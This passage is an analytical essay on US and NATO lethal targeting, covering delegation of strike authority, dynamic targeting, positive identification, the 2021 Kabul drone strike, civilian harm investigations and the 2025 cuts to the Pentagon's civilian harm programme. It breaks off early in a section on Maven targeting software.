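The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a leaked slide indicating that President Obama approved each target but not each individual strike. Once he had approved a person as a target, someone else could decide when to strike, as long as the authority had not expired. In Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, the military controlled the strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Drone strikes*. The more demanding White House approval process therefore did not cover Talon Anvil or the battle for Mosul.

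Trump loosened the policy in 2017. His administration exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from Obama's rules that spring, and in October it adopted new rules that let commanders approve individual strikes if they stayed within a plan for the country concerned. President Joe Biden reintroduced White House approval on an interim basis in January 2021 and signed a permanent policy, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum*, in October 2022. Under this policy, country plans and any changes to them went through two committees of senior officials before reaching the President. The President also generally had to approve the individuals whom the military could target.

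In February 2025, CBS News reported that Trump had again removed limits on commanders' power to authorise air strikes and special operations raids away from conventional battlefields, and had widened the range of people they could target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed the directive during a meeting with American commanders in Germany. CBS relied on officials who knew of the change, so its report is better evidence of the loosening than of the exact limits that remained.

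A dispute later that year showed why it matters to record who holds the authority to strike. On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs, and a second strike killed two survivors. After the Washington Post reported on the second strike in November, the White House said that Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley had ordered the second one within that authority. Many specialists in the law of war argued that killing the survivors was unlawful whoever gave the order. If they are right, Hegseth had no power to authorise the second strike, so delegating authority to Bradley could not have made it lawful.

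### How far down the authority should go

The main argument for delegating strike authority to lower levels of command is speed. A launcher may stay in view for ten minutes, and each additional headquarters that must approve the strike uses up some of that time. Reviews as slow as those in the Kosovo campaign would make most attacks on moving targets impossible. Delay can also lead to deaths, because a launcher that escapes may fire at a city.

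The second argument for delegation is that a subordinate may know more about the target than a senior commander does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving authority over a time-sensitive target to whichever command centre has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. An officer who has watched a street all morning may know that the men on a roof are repairing a water tank, while a general who joins the video feed for the last minute may not be able to tell what they are doing.

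However, the officer closest to the fighting is often under the most pressure to strike. Troops may be asking for help over the radio, and the officer may know them. Delegation also means that more people decide when to strike. Twenty officers applying the same rule about hostile intent will probably draw the line in different places, and the most permissive of them may order the most strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that a tactical mistake can kill civilians, feed enemy propaganda and weaken a coalition.

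Moving the decision to a more senior officer helps only if that officer adds something to it. In both Belgrade and Kunduz, people above the crew had a chance to catch the error and missed it. A general who has the same video and database but less time to study them may add little beyond formal approval.

The case for delegation is strongest when the local officer has better information and someone else still checks the no-strike list, the casualty estimate and the identification. According to its former members, Talon Anvil acted quickly but without much of this checking. Returning engagement authority to a general would not have fixed this by itself, because strikes labelled self-defence did not need the general's approval. Someone outside the cell would have had to review the label soon enough to stop the cell from using it again the next night.

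## Dynamic and time-sensitive targeting

US and NATO forces carry out dynamic targeting in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine adds a seventh step, exploit, between engage and assess, in which the force uses any opportunity the strike has created.

These steps belong to phase 5 of the targeting cycle. Planned targets also go through them, as a last check on earlier decisions. Staff have to develop and validate an unanticipated target while somebody keeps it in view.

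### From detection to strike

In the invented port example, a drone sees a long truck leave a quarry at 14:00. The truck could be a missile launcher or a crane lorry.

In the find step, the operators and analysts decide whether the truck deserves more attention. They can treat it as a possible target for today, pass it to the deliberate process, keep looking, or discard it. They can decide quickly because intelligence staff studied how the enemy uses its launchers, marked likely hiding places and sent the drone to watch the quarry before the operation.

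In the fix step, staff identify the truck and locate it precisely enough for the weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay within reach, which limits the time for everything else. Analysts could spend weeks on the function and position of a fixed radar, and send a doubtful case to outside agencies for vetting, but they may have only minutes for the truck. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not list vetting among the dynamic steps, although they describe the later validation as a check on "vetted entities". If nobody knew about the truck beforehand, the check on the intelligence probably depends on the analysts on shift.

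Sensors then track the truck until the strike is over. If they lose it behind a hill, staff normally have to fix its position again, because the next long truck they see may be a different one. NATO also uses this step to learn the routines of nearby civilians, since a truck may pass a dozen sites in an hour and staff can't rely on an earlier study of one site, as they can for a planned strike.

Most of the formal checks come in the target step. Operations staff validate the target, check it against the no-strike and restricted lists, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and keep other aircraft clear before the holder of engagement authority decides whether to engage. Deliberate targeting includes all these checks too, but in dynamic targeting a few officers in an operations centre do what a board would otherwise do at a scheduled meeting.

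The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the target step can be slow and allow staff to start it during the earlier steps. This saves time, but staff may finish a collateral damage estimate before anyone has established that a suspicious truck is a launcher. By then an aircraft may be on its way, and raising a doubt would mean interrupting the mission.

In the engage step, the crew has to receive and understand the order. US forces also carry out combat identification, characterising the objects in the area accurately enough to decide whether to fire. This starts before the attack and continues during it, so the crew can still stop if a school bus pulls up beside the target.

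The assess step is a first look at the result. If the weapon clearly missed, the commander may authorise another attack. Otherwise, staff normally wait for a fuller assessment before recommending one.

An armed drone can carry out all six steps by itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft able to detect, identify and attack a target may need only "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The same few people may then find the target, identify it and propose the strike, which leaves fewer chances for someone new to check the evidence.

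### The time-sensitive target matrix

A task force that expects to encounter missile launchers can settle many questions in advance and record the answers in a time-sensitive target matrix, a table with one row for each kind of target. In NATO's 2021 procedure, the Joint Targeting Coordination Board develops the matrix and the task force commander approves it. The commander also recommends the categories of time-sensitive target to the North Atlantic Council for approval, and must limit their number because having too many would make it hard to prioritize among them.

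NATO's sample matrix has a row for a loaded launcher for the Nodong, a North Korean ballistic missile with a range of roughly 1,000 kilometres or more. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what the row does not specify.

| Heading in the matrix | Entry for a loaded Nodong launcher | What officers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Second, and ahead of all planned targets | Which aircraft to divert |
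| Target set and type | Missiles; loaded Nodong launcher | Whether this truck is a Nodong launcher, and whether it is loaded |
| Desired effect | Destroy it or disable it | Which of the two to attempt |
| Engagement authority | Task force commander | Whether to approve this strike |
| Rules of engagement | Rule 231 | Whether the facts satisfy the rule |
| Risk to friendly forces | High | Whether the plan stays within that risk |
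| Authorised collateral damage estimate | Level 5 | What the estimate is |
| Positive identification | Input from intelligence and operations staff | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Remarks | If it can reach NATO forces or key infrastructure, attack at once with anything available | Whether it can reach them |
| Coordination | Time-sensitive target cell or coordination element | Which component carries out the strike |

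The matrix fixes the importance of the target, the level of command that decides and the collateral damage level that command may authorise. The people on duty establish the facts. Some of the matrix's conditions may exclude very little. For example, a Nodong has a range of 1,000 kilometres and could reach NATO forces from almost anywhere in a typical theatre, so the condition on range would nearly always be met.

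The entry for positive identification lists the staff who contribute but gives no standard of evidence. The commander has to set that standard in separate guidance. The sample also contains at least one apparent error, where it lists detention as an alternative to destroying a Scud launcher.

The treatment of time-sensitive targets varies by target type. The row for political leaders calls for action as soon as possible without disturbing priority targets on the approved list. The row for military leaders allows killing only if detention is not possible.

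Officers in time-sensitive target cells, at the task force and in its components, apply the matrix. Each cell must include specialists in fires (the use of weapons and other means against targets), intelligence and targeting. The required minimum doesn't include a lawyer, though NATO calls for timely access to legal and political advisers. The air operations centre usually coordinates the strikes. A component can also declare "component critical targets", which matter to its part of the battle and may rank just below the task force's time-sensitive targets.

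### Accepting more risk

NATO recognizes that a force may have to accept more risk to hit a time-sensitive target. The task force commander states the acceptable level of risk in the guidance and the matrix, and staff assess the risk again when they brief the holder of engagement authority. The commander therefore accepts the risk for a type of target in advance, and another officer may apply that decision to a specific target, such as a truck.

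Dynamic and time-sensitive targeting carries risks to the force itself, from friendly fire or from taking aircraft away from other tasks, as well as to the success of the operation and to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff weigh similar risks against the danger of letting the target go. In their example, a commander in a major war might accept more risk to civilians and friendly troops to attack weapons of mass destruction quickly. In a limited operation, the risk of collateral damage might require slower and more detailed coordination.

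A commander may risk losing an aircraft and its crew to an air-defence battery, but may not accept excessive civilian harm, because proportionality applies to every attack.

Neither list mentions the risk of misidentifying the target. NATO allows a commander to accept a higher risk and attack certain targets "immediately upon detection", provided that the attack complies with the law of armed conflict. That law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target first, so a crew may not attack straight after the find step, before staff identify the target in the fix step, although the phrase read literally would allow it. But an officer under pressure may have only the matrix open, which lists the risk as "high" and includes the instruction to attack at once.

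The Joint Chiefs of Staff want commanders to explain their intent clearly enough that an officer on the scene can act when there is no time for full coordination. Clear guidance can prevent slow strikes, and it can also prevent reckless ones if commanders specify which targets are not worth the risk.

### Positive identification and doubt

Positive identification is the "reasonable certainty" required before an attack. NATO's definition has two components, the target's function and its location. NATO and the Joint Chiefs of Staff both list ways to achieve positive identification, including visual recognition, electronic sensors and the transponders that distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. NATO also lists biometric data for identifying people.

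Neither text gives a percentage for the standard. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led American forces in the Middle East and Afghanistan, treated it as fairly permissive. At a U.S. Central Command (2021) briefing on a mistaken strike in Kabul, he said that his forces had acted on "reasonable certainty" and that, as a matter of policy, later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard. President Obama's 2013 rules for strikes away from active battlefields, for instance, had required "near certainty".

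The listed methods work best on equipment such as launchers, which have a distinctive shape, and air-defence radars, which have a distinctive signal. A car bomb looks like an ordinary car, so observers have to infer its function from where it goes and what people put in it. NATO expects the commander to set a minimum standard of identification for time-sensitive targets, which may require several sensors or sources, especially in a city. Several sources help only if they could contradict each other. Three drones filming the same car can confirm its location, but none of them can see inside a closed boot.

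If doubt remains, NATO presumes that normally civilian objects are in civilian use. The United States rejected this presumption in 2021, in a reservation that closely followed the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* as it stood in December 2016.

In July 2023 the Pentagon revised that part of the manual, section 5.4.3.2. Commanders and other decision-makers must now presume that persons and objects are protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The older text had denied this presumption. The reservation printed in NATO's 2021 edition predates the revision, so it is a poor guide to the American position since then.

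The two presumptions still differ. If a launcher may be hidden in a barn, and the only evidence is a set of tyre tracks and one intercepted call, a strict reading of NATO's sentence protects the barn as long as there is doubt. Under the American manual, a commander could decide that the tracks and the call "indicate" a military objective while still having some doubt. Lawyers can narrow the gap by reading NATO's "doubt" as substantial doubt. Neither text specifies how much evidence is enough, and neither presumption does much to protect a civilian when everyone in the operations centre is wrongly certain that the person is a lawful target.

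### Civilian harm in fast and planned strikes

The 2003 invasion of Iraq allows a rough comparison of planned and time-sensitive strikes. Human Rights Watch, which sent researchers to Iraq for about five weeks after the main fighting, concluded in *Off Target* (2003) that air strikes on planned, fixed targets had apparently caused few civilian casualties. Time-sensitive strikes on Iraqi leaders had a far worse record. American air commanders counted 156 time-sensitive targets, 50 of which were leaders, and none of those 50 strikes killed its intended target. By the researchers' count, one strike in Basra killed 17 civilians and another in the Mansour district of Baghdad killed 18.

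Human Rights Watch put much of the blame on American forces' use of intercepted satellite phone calls to locate the leaders. The intercepts gave positions accurate only to within 100 metres. A circle with that radius covers about 31,400 square metres, enough for about a hundred houses if each stood on a 300-square-metre plot. A guided bomb could land within metres of its coordinates and still hit the wrong house. In the terms NATO later adopted, the location component of the identification had failed.

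These strikes differed from the planned ones in their targets as well as their speed. Leaders were hiding in residential districts and moving often, while many fixed targets were barracks and headquarters that the Iraqis had already left. Human Rights Watch also had no access to the classified intelligence behind each strike. Its findings are strong evidence against using a phone's rough position to choose which house to strike, but weaker evidence about time-sensitive targeting in general.

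A later Human Rights Watch report, *"Troops in Contact"* (2008), came closer to a direct comparison of planned and unplanned strikes. It counted 13 air strikes in Afghanistan in 2006 that killed 116 civilians, and 22 in 2007 that killed 321. Only two of these 35 strikes, one in each year, were planned in advance. Most of the rest were rapid strikes in support of troops on the ground.

Two out of 35 is about 6 percent, but without the total number of strikes of each kind, that figure doesn't show which kind was more likely to kill civilians. If planned strikes also made up about 6 percent of all strikes in those years, they were just as likely to kill civilians as the rapid ones. Many of the rapid strikes would count as combat engagement or self-defence under NATO's 2021 definitions, so they aren't a sample of dynamic targeting alone.

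Michael McNerney and colleagues studied the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, for RAND, an American research organisation. *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022) draws on interviews, strike and casualty data, and satellite images. It cites estimates of 744 to 1,600 civilian deaths and reports that 60 to 80 percent of the city was uninhabitable after the battle.

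Many strikes supported Syrian partner forces as they advanced, which left little time for the work of planning a target. But the coalition had also surrounded the city, leaving Islamic State's fighters no way out, and it relied heavily on air strikes and artillery because it had few of its own troops there. Islamic State stopped civilians from leaving. The casualty estimates are totals for the battle, so they cannot be used to work out how many people died because a strike was dynamic. A careful deliberate strike in the same streets might also have killed families inside buildings, where drones could not see them.

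A fair test of whether haste increases civilian deaths would compare strikes on similar targets, in similar districts and with similar weapons, that differed mainly in preparation time. Militaries keep most of the necessary data secret, and the label "dynamic" may be unreliable if units classify urgent strikes as self-defence. The public evidence is consistent with such an increase but is not sufficient to estimate its size.

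### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at the airport. Three days later an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla about three kilometres from the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker.

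McKenzie classed the attack as a self-defence strike, so it did not have to follow the dynamic targeting procedure. The team still had to find, identify and follow a target before attacking it, and McKenzie gave a detailed timetable of these steps. In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them contradictory. Several reports mentioned a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Another lead pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using, and as many as six drones watched it that morning.

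| Local time | What the drones showed, according to U.S. Central Command | Why it fitted the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | A white Corolla reached the compound, and a man there handed over a bag | The car matched the reports, and so did the place |
| 09:35 | The car reached a second compound | The team did not know that it contained a charity's office |
| 11:19 | Three men unloaded bags and jugs | At about this time, a report arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies |
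| 14:00 to 15:47 | The car returned to the charity's compound, where men loaded the boot | The team judged the load to be explosives |
| 16:51 | The car backed into a courtyard | It was closer to the airport than at any time that day |
| 16:53 | The missile hit the car | |

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the main review. He was outside the strike planners' chain of command and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The full report is classified. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a short public summary, attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns.

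The first link was the weak one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said told reporters that it was reasonable to take an interest in the car because of where it had been. He thought the intelligence had probably been sound and the mistake was deciding that it referred to "that house and that car". McKenzie had gone further in September, insisting that the first compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K, because rockets were fired from there the next day. Even if he was right about the compound, the car's visit to it did not show that the car carried a bomb.

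Once the team had made that link, it read ordinary behaviour as confirmation. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, so the team found the bag handed over at the compound suspicious. When men loaded a car, the team thought they were loading explosives.

Such observations should have added little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in 20 cars visiting the compound carried a bomb, and that a bomber was twice as likely as an innocent visitor to collect a bag. The odds that a car carried a bomb would be 1 to 19 before the bag and 2 to 19 after it, or about 10 percent. Two more observations of the same strength, such as heavy jugs and a long stop, would raise the odds to 8 to 19, or about 30 percent. That would justify further surveillance but fall short of reasonable certainty. Even the 30 percent figure assumes that the three observations are independent, although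 one day's work for a charity could explain all of them.

Better evidence about the charity's compound might have stopped the sequence of events that led to the strike. The car first stopped there at 09:35, more than seven hours before the strike. Deliberate targeting requires analysts to establish what a building is and what happens in it, but nobody in Kabul succeeded in doing this for the building where the supposed bomb was loaded. The team had limited time and was also following other threats and vehicles, and American forces had almost no way left to send someone to look.

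The way the teams communicated made a challenge less likely. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the drone operators and other supporting teams could give the strike cell extra context only through a secure chat system. A typed remark is easy to miss when dozens of warnings are arriving, and it is harder to press than a spoken objection.

McKenzie stressed that the strike had not been rushed, because the cell had watched the car for eight hours. At the same briefing, he said his forces had lacked the time to study the pattern of life around it. Both statements can be true, because the cell spent the eight hours watching the car, which was in the courtyard for only about two minutes before the missile hit. The cell reported two adult men there. Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound, and CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike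 that killed 10* quotes Said as certain that nobody noticed the child at the time.

The team waited until the car was stationary and set the missile's fuze to detonate inside it. These precautions would have reduced the harm to people farther away if the courtyard had been empty, but they could do little to protect children standing close to the car.

The same belief shaped how the explosion was interpreted. The missile's impact produced a large fireball, and the cell reported a secondary explosion, which seemed to prove that the car had carried a bomb. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause, though it could not rule out a small amount of explosive. Analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, according to a New York Times account relayed by Common Dreams, but three days later General Mark Milley, the Chairman of the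 Joint Chiefs, still called the strike "righteous". The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that the Times drew on Central Command's own investigation, of which the military released 66 partly redacted pages under the Freedom of Information Act.

Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. He called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). His finding is compatible with the outcome because the law judges a decision by the information reasonably available at the time. It also shows a limit of both presumptions about civilian status, which protect someone only when that person's status is uncertain. The strike cell was convinced that it had found a bomber.

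He recommended better information sharing, a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike, and measures against confirmation bias. One proposal, reported in Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), was to place a "red team" with the strike cell to question its conclusions. In Kabul, such a team might have asked by mid-morning how an innocent driver would have behaved differently. It would have needed the original video and a direct line to the officer approving the strike. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an intelligence officer raised doubts by telephone, but the mission went ahead.

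Said limited his recommendations to urgent, defensive strikes in cities, and McKenzie likewise argued that ordinary counterterrorism strikes allow much more time to study a target. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* counters that the case raises questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. This objection has force because analysts also infer people's roles from their movements and contacts when a strike is less urgent. More time would help if analysts used it to find out whose office the car had visited. If they had followed the car for another eight hours with the same theory about its driver, they could have seen more bags and jugs and become more confident in that theory.

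## Records, damage assessment and civilian harm investigations

An error in a target set, a standard of identification or a casualty threshold can affect every strike that relies on it, whereas wrongly approving a single target affects one strike. Checks before a strike compare the target with the approved criteria, so they can't show that the criteria are wrong, but the results of earlier strikes can. For example, the North Atlantic Council will learn that "electric power" was too broad a target set only if someone reports how strikes on a power grid affected the town it supplied.

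### What damage assessment measures

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019), which NATO also cites, sets out the American procedure in three parts. Battle damage assessment covers the effect on the target and on the enemy's wider system. Munitions effectiveness assessment examines whether the weapon, fuze and tactics worked. Collateral damage assessment covers the harm to everything else. These assessments can lead to a recommendation to attack again. The Joint Chiefs have since replaced the 2019 text and added interim guidance in September 2024.

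According to NATO, analysts certified in collateral damage estimation should determine and document the actual damage after a strike. They know the method well enough to compare the damage with the estimate, but an analyst who made the estimate has a reason to find it accurate.

Suppose the force bombs the radar-control bunker in the invented port example. A satellite image shows a collapsed roof, and the radars stop transmitting, so the staff can be fairly confident that the strike worked. The image also shows that a wall of the boarding house has fallen, but the staff can't tell from it who was asleep behind the wall, and neighbours may have buried the dead before the next satellite pass. Even if a body is visible, the staff may not be able to tell whether the person was a fighter.

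For *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested assessments made from the air by visiting the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample came from a few areas, so it doesn't give a rate for the whole campaign, but the choice of areas is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

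Missed casualties can also make the forecasts worse. In a hypothetical case, staff forecast 80 civilian casualties from 40 strikes, and the strikes cause 200. If assessors find only one casualty in five, they record 40. The staff then conclude that their method predicts twice the true harm and relax it, even though the true harm was two and a half times the forecast. The routine updates that the Pentagon described to Defense Daily can correct the forecasts only if analysts have found most of the casualties.

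### Tracking and investigating civilian harm

Under the 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, staff who track civilian casualties should consider recording each casualty's age and sex, to help reduce harm in future operations. If most of the people injured in strikes near a port were children, for instance, staff might discover that the strikes coincided with the end of the school day.

When the US military receives a report of civilian harm, it conducts an initial review and then, if there is enough information, assesses whether a US operation caused the harm. A commander may also order a full investigation into how it happened. The Joint Chiefs issued an instruction on this work in July 2024, but the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the instruction set no minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to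 consult. Two commands could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

The process usually starts with a report, so harm that nobody reports may never enter it. US law requires the Pentagon's policy to give the public a way to submit allegations. After American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, tried to send evidence to US Southern Command. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the command had no means of handling it and that the Pentagon told Airwars to send it to a small office near Washington instead.

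The Pentagon's annual report confirmed that its spring 2025 air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Airwars, an outside monitor, collected reports of at least 224 deaths. Most of the 153 died in two strikes, so a thorough review of those two decisions would cover most of the harm the Pentagon acknowledges.

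The gap was much wider in the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in May that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after his forces had used 13,629 munitions. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents, though some of the local reports it relies on may be wrong about who carried out an attack. According to The Intercept, Cooper also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The single investigation is therefore very weak evidence that little harm occurred.

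### Records of decisions and advice

NATO requires formal records of decisions and advice, especially in phases 2 and 4. An investigator can use these records to see what evidence the validation board had, whether the lawyer had doubts and who held engagement authority.

For a target that appears suddenly, staff make most of these decisions during phase 5. NATO's wording doesn't exempt them from keeping records, but the evidence is more likely to be in chat logs, drone video and radio recordings than in board minutes. Someone has to save it before the next shift begins. Even if every record is saved, the file will lack any fact that nobody entered, such as the Chinese embassy's new address in Belgrade in 1999.

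American record-keeping was already weak before the recent cuts. In 2021 the DoD Inspector General found that Central Command and its subordinate units had followed doctrine and procedures before strikes but had handled their casualty records inconsistently. Without complete records, the command could neither show that those units had followed policy nor learn from their mistakes.

### How a finding changes the next strike

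The right person to act on a finding depends on what went wrong.

| What the review finds | What may need to change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| A building on the target list is a school | The target list and the no-strike list | The regional commander (US); normally the task force commander (NATO) |
| A unit approves strikes without adequate checks | The delegation of engagement authority | The commander who delegated it, or a higher one |
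| Strikes on the grid keep cutting off the water supply | The target set or the conditions attached to it | The North Atlantic Council; in the US system, the President or the Secretary of Defense |
| Casualty estimates are consistently too low | The estimation method | The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose method NATO uses |

A task force commander can correct a no-strike list within the hour, but a finding about a target set must go through SHAPE and the Military Committee to the Council. Each headquarters along the way may decide that the finding describes only an isolated incident.

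Doctrine does not clearly require anyone to make these changes. NATO lists four products of phase 6: an assessment of the effects, an assessment of whether to manage any undesired effects, recommendations on striking again, and recommendations to remove targets from the prioritised list. NATO's stated reason for removing a target is that the strike has achieved its effect, so these products do not explicitly cover a target that was wrong from the start. Staff dealing with undesired effects can ask a higher headquarters for guidance, but much of the passage on this concerns hostile propaganda.

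The American rules go further. A 2023 Pentagon instruction requires the regional and other major commands to have processes for applying lessons from civilian harm, but leaves them to decide whether a particular finding justifies a lower casualty threshold or a narrower delegation of authority.

A 2022 plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for levels of certainty across its doctrine, as part of an effort to prevent misidentification. The Joint Staff copied terms from its intelligence doctrine into other publications. The DoD Inspector General thought this was inadequate because joint doctrine is "official advice only and not directive", and because nobody had set the level of confidence an engagement authority needs for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had required neither a directive nor a defined level. That was a fair reading of the plan,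 but officers still have no common measure of "reasonable certainty".

Once a review establishes a specific fact, such as that a building is a school, the next commander may not ignore it, because it is part of the information reasonably available. There is no equally direct legal duty to change a threshold that has produced too many bad decisions.

### The American civilian harm programme

The United States tried to make this kind of learning routine through its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. In an interview carried by Central Florida Public Media (2025), Joseph Votel, who led Central Command during Donald Trump's first term, traced the programme's origins to that administration's campaign against Islamic State. Press investigations of strikes in Syria and Afghanistan, including the Kabul strike of August 2021, added pressure for reform.

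In August 2022 the Pentagon published an action plan covering everything from planning to investigation, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. Regional commands would get specialists who studied where civilians lived and what they depended on. "Red teams" would challenge target identifications, and a shared database would hold reports of harm. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress also required by law, would train staff and collect lessons. In December 2023, DoDI 3000.17 made much of this binding policy.

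By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives (the DoD Inspector General gives both figures) and partly completed the rest. The programme's steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, many offices struggled to hire qualified people, and users who tested the database found it unusable. The auditors still judged that the database had been on track for a first release in October 2025.

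### The cuts since 2025

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army's leadership each proposed closing the Center or greatly reducing it. In March, officials told staff at the programme's policy office and at the Center that both would close, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. Formally closing the Center required congressional approval, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), and in May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law behind the Center. By June the Army had folded the Center into other policy offices, which one Army official described as streamlining (*Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields*, 2025).

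The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Across the department, the programme's staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had one person left. The Army also stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors.

In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington or abolish the programme. According to Defense One, nine chose the 65 percent cut and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification". The warning is significant evidence because it comes from people who order strikes and had little to gain by exaggerating the value of restraints on themselves.

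Even so, it is a prediction. Civilian deaths rose in Yemen after the cuts began, but so did the number of American strikes, and no public data separates the two causes. The effect on learning is easier to establish. Current and former officials told The Intercept that the Center's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including the school strike in Minab, Iran, and that the department had "boxed out" the Center when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen. One of these officials, Wes Bryant, had lost his job there. The DoD Inspector General documented the loss of staff, the database and the steering committee's meetings, so the evidence for those losses doesn't depend on his account.

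### The removal of senior military lawyers

On 21 February 2025, Hegseth announced that he was seeking new judge advocates general, the most senior uniformed lawyers, for the Army, Navy and Air Force. He dismissed Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force. According to the Associated Press, he said that they were not well suited to the job and that he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the President's orders.

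Lawyers in each command, rather than either of these officers, were responsible for reviewing individual strikes, and federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with those lawyers' independent advice. The judge advocates general influence that advice indirectly, through training, assignments and promotions. A more immediate danger is that a lawyer who has seen two superiors dismissed will not voice a doubt. This would be very hard to detect, because the unspoken objection would not appear in the record of advice.

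There is little public evidence that the dismissals affected targeting. NBC News reported in November 2025 that Southern Command's senior lawyer had questioned the legality of the planned strikes on suspected drug boats, and that more senior officials had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers with knowledge of the operation had raised concerns. If the report is right, at least one lawyer still objected months after the dismissals, but his objection did not stop the strikes.

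### New doctrine and the Pentagon's account

The doctrine gained material on civilian harm while the programme shrank. The Joint Staff had already added lessons from the programme to the September 2024 edition of JP 3-60. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that an "enhanced focus" on mitigating civilian harm was one of the main changes in the April 2026 edition. The spokesperson said the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and other sources. The new text may therefore draw heavily on work done before the cuts.

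The Pentagon says it complies with the law. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, told the auditors in December 2025 that the department had appointed the senior official Congress required and that the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan and said policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The DoD Inspector General disagreed, because the law also requires that official to oversee a working policy and gives the Center specific tasks. The Inspector General found that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction, but did not find that it had broken the law.

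Colby later changed his position. In April 2026 he proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time posts, about 35 percent of its former size, and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Defense One reported in August that the commanders supported the plan, which would let every regional command rebuild its team. In his memo, Colby wrote that the smaller staff could handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to those harmed.

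The Center has meanwhile tried to make up for some of the lost labour by building a prototype AI assistant that helps military staff analyse information about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to produce these assessments by 97 percent, according to the Center's unreleased annual report, which The Intercept obtained. That figure measures only speed, not how many schools or clinics the assessments missed.

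## How software that proposes targets enters the process

Algorithmic nomination is the use of software to propose a person or object as a candidate target for human review. The main American system for this is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. US forces were using it in every combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo that month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out to make it a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding.

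### Two meanings of "nomination"

In NATO's 2021 doctrine, a board usually validates a target before a component nominates it, that is, asks the commander to approve action against it.

People who write about military AI often use "nominate" for a much earlier step, in which a program marks a shape in an image, or a name in a pile of reports, before anyone has examined it. The nearest term in American doctrine is the target development nomination list, but objects on that list already have a basic record, whereas a new detection may have only a position and a label.

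The two meanings are easy to confuse in a headquarters. An officer trained on NATO's text who hears that software has "nominated" a launcher could assume that a board has already reviewed the launcher.

### A detection's route through Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with software. The Maven Smart System shows such detections on a digital map alongside other intelligence. In March 2026, Palantir posted a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how a detection moves through the system. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes the demonstration and the data that feed such systems.

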